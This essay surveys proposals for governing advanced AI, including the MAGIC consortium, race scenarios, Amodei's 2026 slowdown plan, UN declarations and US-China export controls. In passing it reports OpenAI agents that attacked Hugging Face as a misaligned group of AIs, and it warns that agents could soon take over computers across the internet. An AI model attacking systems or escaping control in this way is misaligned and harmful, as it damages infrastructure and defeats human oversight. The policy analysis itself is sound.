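
### A single joint project

Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, proposes a way to end the race without giving up AGI. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), addressed to the leaders attending Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, calls for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only AGI project in the world. In a closed facility with an isolated network, scientists from all the member countries would study how to control highly advanced systems. They could build such systems once they and world leaders had strong evidence that it was safe, and everyone would share the benefits.

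Outside the consortium, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in the draft treaty. Companies working somewhat below that limit would have to show that their systems were safe, under the supervision of MAGIC or a regulator it approved. Smaller projects would be exempt from MAGIC's rules.

MAGIC would also prepare for emergencies. Regulators would watch for signs of danger, have a fast way to alert one another, and be able to halt training runs or withdraw models already in use. They would hold regular drills to time their response. Governments could adopt this part of the plan under almost any of the other arrangements.

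A single project removes the pressure to hurry. It also gives countries a reason to comply that a plain ban lacks, because members can expect a share of the results. Miotti compares MAGIC to CERN, the European physics laboratory, but the failed Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons is a closer comparison. CERN's founding agreement rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public, while MAGIC would have to keep its most important results secret, and those results could decide the balance of power.

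The consortium's staff would also learn how to build a system banned everywhere else. A member country could recall its scientists and start its own project, or the country hosting the facility could seize it. Spreading the chips over several countries, so that no member could finish a training run alone, would reduce the risk of seizure but would not stop scientists from taking ideas home. A joint project could also still lose control of its AI. It would have more time to be careful, but its members might become impatient for the benefits they had been promised.

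### Trying to win

A government might decide that its rival will never stop pursuing advanced AI, and that the safest course is to build it first. In the "US National Project" scenario, the US government would race to do so and then use the technology to control AI development everywhere. This would leave only one American developer, which might allow stronger safeguards and better protection against theft.

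*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists seven things such a project would have to do: stay ahead of other countries, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid a war, overcome technical limits, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. If it had a 90% chance of succeeding at each, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 48% chance of succeeding at all seven. Independence is a crude assumption, since a large lead would help with several of these problems. But some of the aims also conflict, because trying to gain a decisive advantage might lead a nuclear-armed rival to attack.

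### The slowdown proposals of September 2026

Company leaders have also called for slower AI development. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slowing down, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of AIs might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

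Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether the company kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. The second step is harder because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so Amodei thinks some forms of it will need government support.

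ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of international agreement in Amodei's plan. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test all models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

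This applies selective curbing to speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed otherwise. Supporters of a ban mostly dispute his claim about safety.

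Critics doubt the companies' motives for proposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. He objects to letting the industry police itself. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes the proposals to a wish to keep control of the market and notes that the same companies were still adding computing power and preparing new models. The industry is divided, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

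A sincere proposal can still favour the company that makes it. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls on chips, so China would be agreeing to stay behind. Suppose mutual restraint in the game is worth 75 to the leading country and 45 to the other, instead of 60 to each. The leader would then prefer mutual restraint to racing alone if the risk from a single racer was above 25%, but the country behind would prefer it only if that risk was above 55%. A government that wants its rival to accept a limit on how fast it develops AI may therefore have to offer something in return, such as chips for monitored data centres or a share in the benefits of AI.

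### What governments have agreed to

At the UN General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026). On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to test models before deployment and admit independent evaluators. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI reaches certain levels of ability. It does not propose giving the institution power to order anyone to stop. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories.

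President Trump rejected international control the next day, telling the Assembly that the United States would oppose any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for AI and that he would not stifle its growth, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A day later, Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

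Before Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping that month, Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (2026) reported that experts thought such an agreement unlikely. The two did not agree to a slowdown, but the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should remain under human control. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks mentioned it.

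A hotline could prevent a false alarm from leading to an attack, and it is one of the first steps that Scher and colleagues recommend. But it relies on each government to report its own accidents, and it gives neither side a way to check whether the other is racing.

France has gathered support for the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, and by 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The declaration promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States and China were not among the first signatories.

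At the Barbados summit on 23 November, Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for advanced AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He also pointed to the UN's new scientific panel, which is meant to give every country the same evidence. If the panel persuaded Washington and Beijing that the danger was high, it could help turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

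China has taken a step with more legal force but a different purpose. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them over the internet, and exempts technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

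| Measure in 2026 | Legal force | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on foreign data centres | Binding since 19 November | Chinese companies' access to American chips |
| China's export controls | Draft, with registration required meanwhile | Exports of Chinese AI technology |
| US and Chinese hotline | Political commitment | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Nothing by law |
| Declaration by 22 leaders | None | Nothing |
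| Paris Call | None | Nothing |
| Guterres's proposed framework | None unless governments adopt it | Nothing yet |

The two measures with legal force are meant to keep technology from other countries. Neither limits what American or Chinese developers may build at home, as a ban or an agreed speed limit would have to. Export controls might still help with a later agreement, because governments that already track chips and models could verify it more easily. For now, each country's controls give the other more reason to become self-sufficient.

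If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right, AI agents could be able to take over much of the internet before governments finish the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor would have to hold governments to the deadline.
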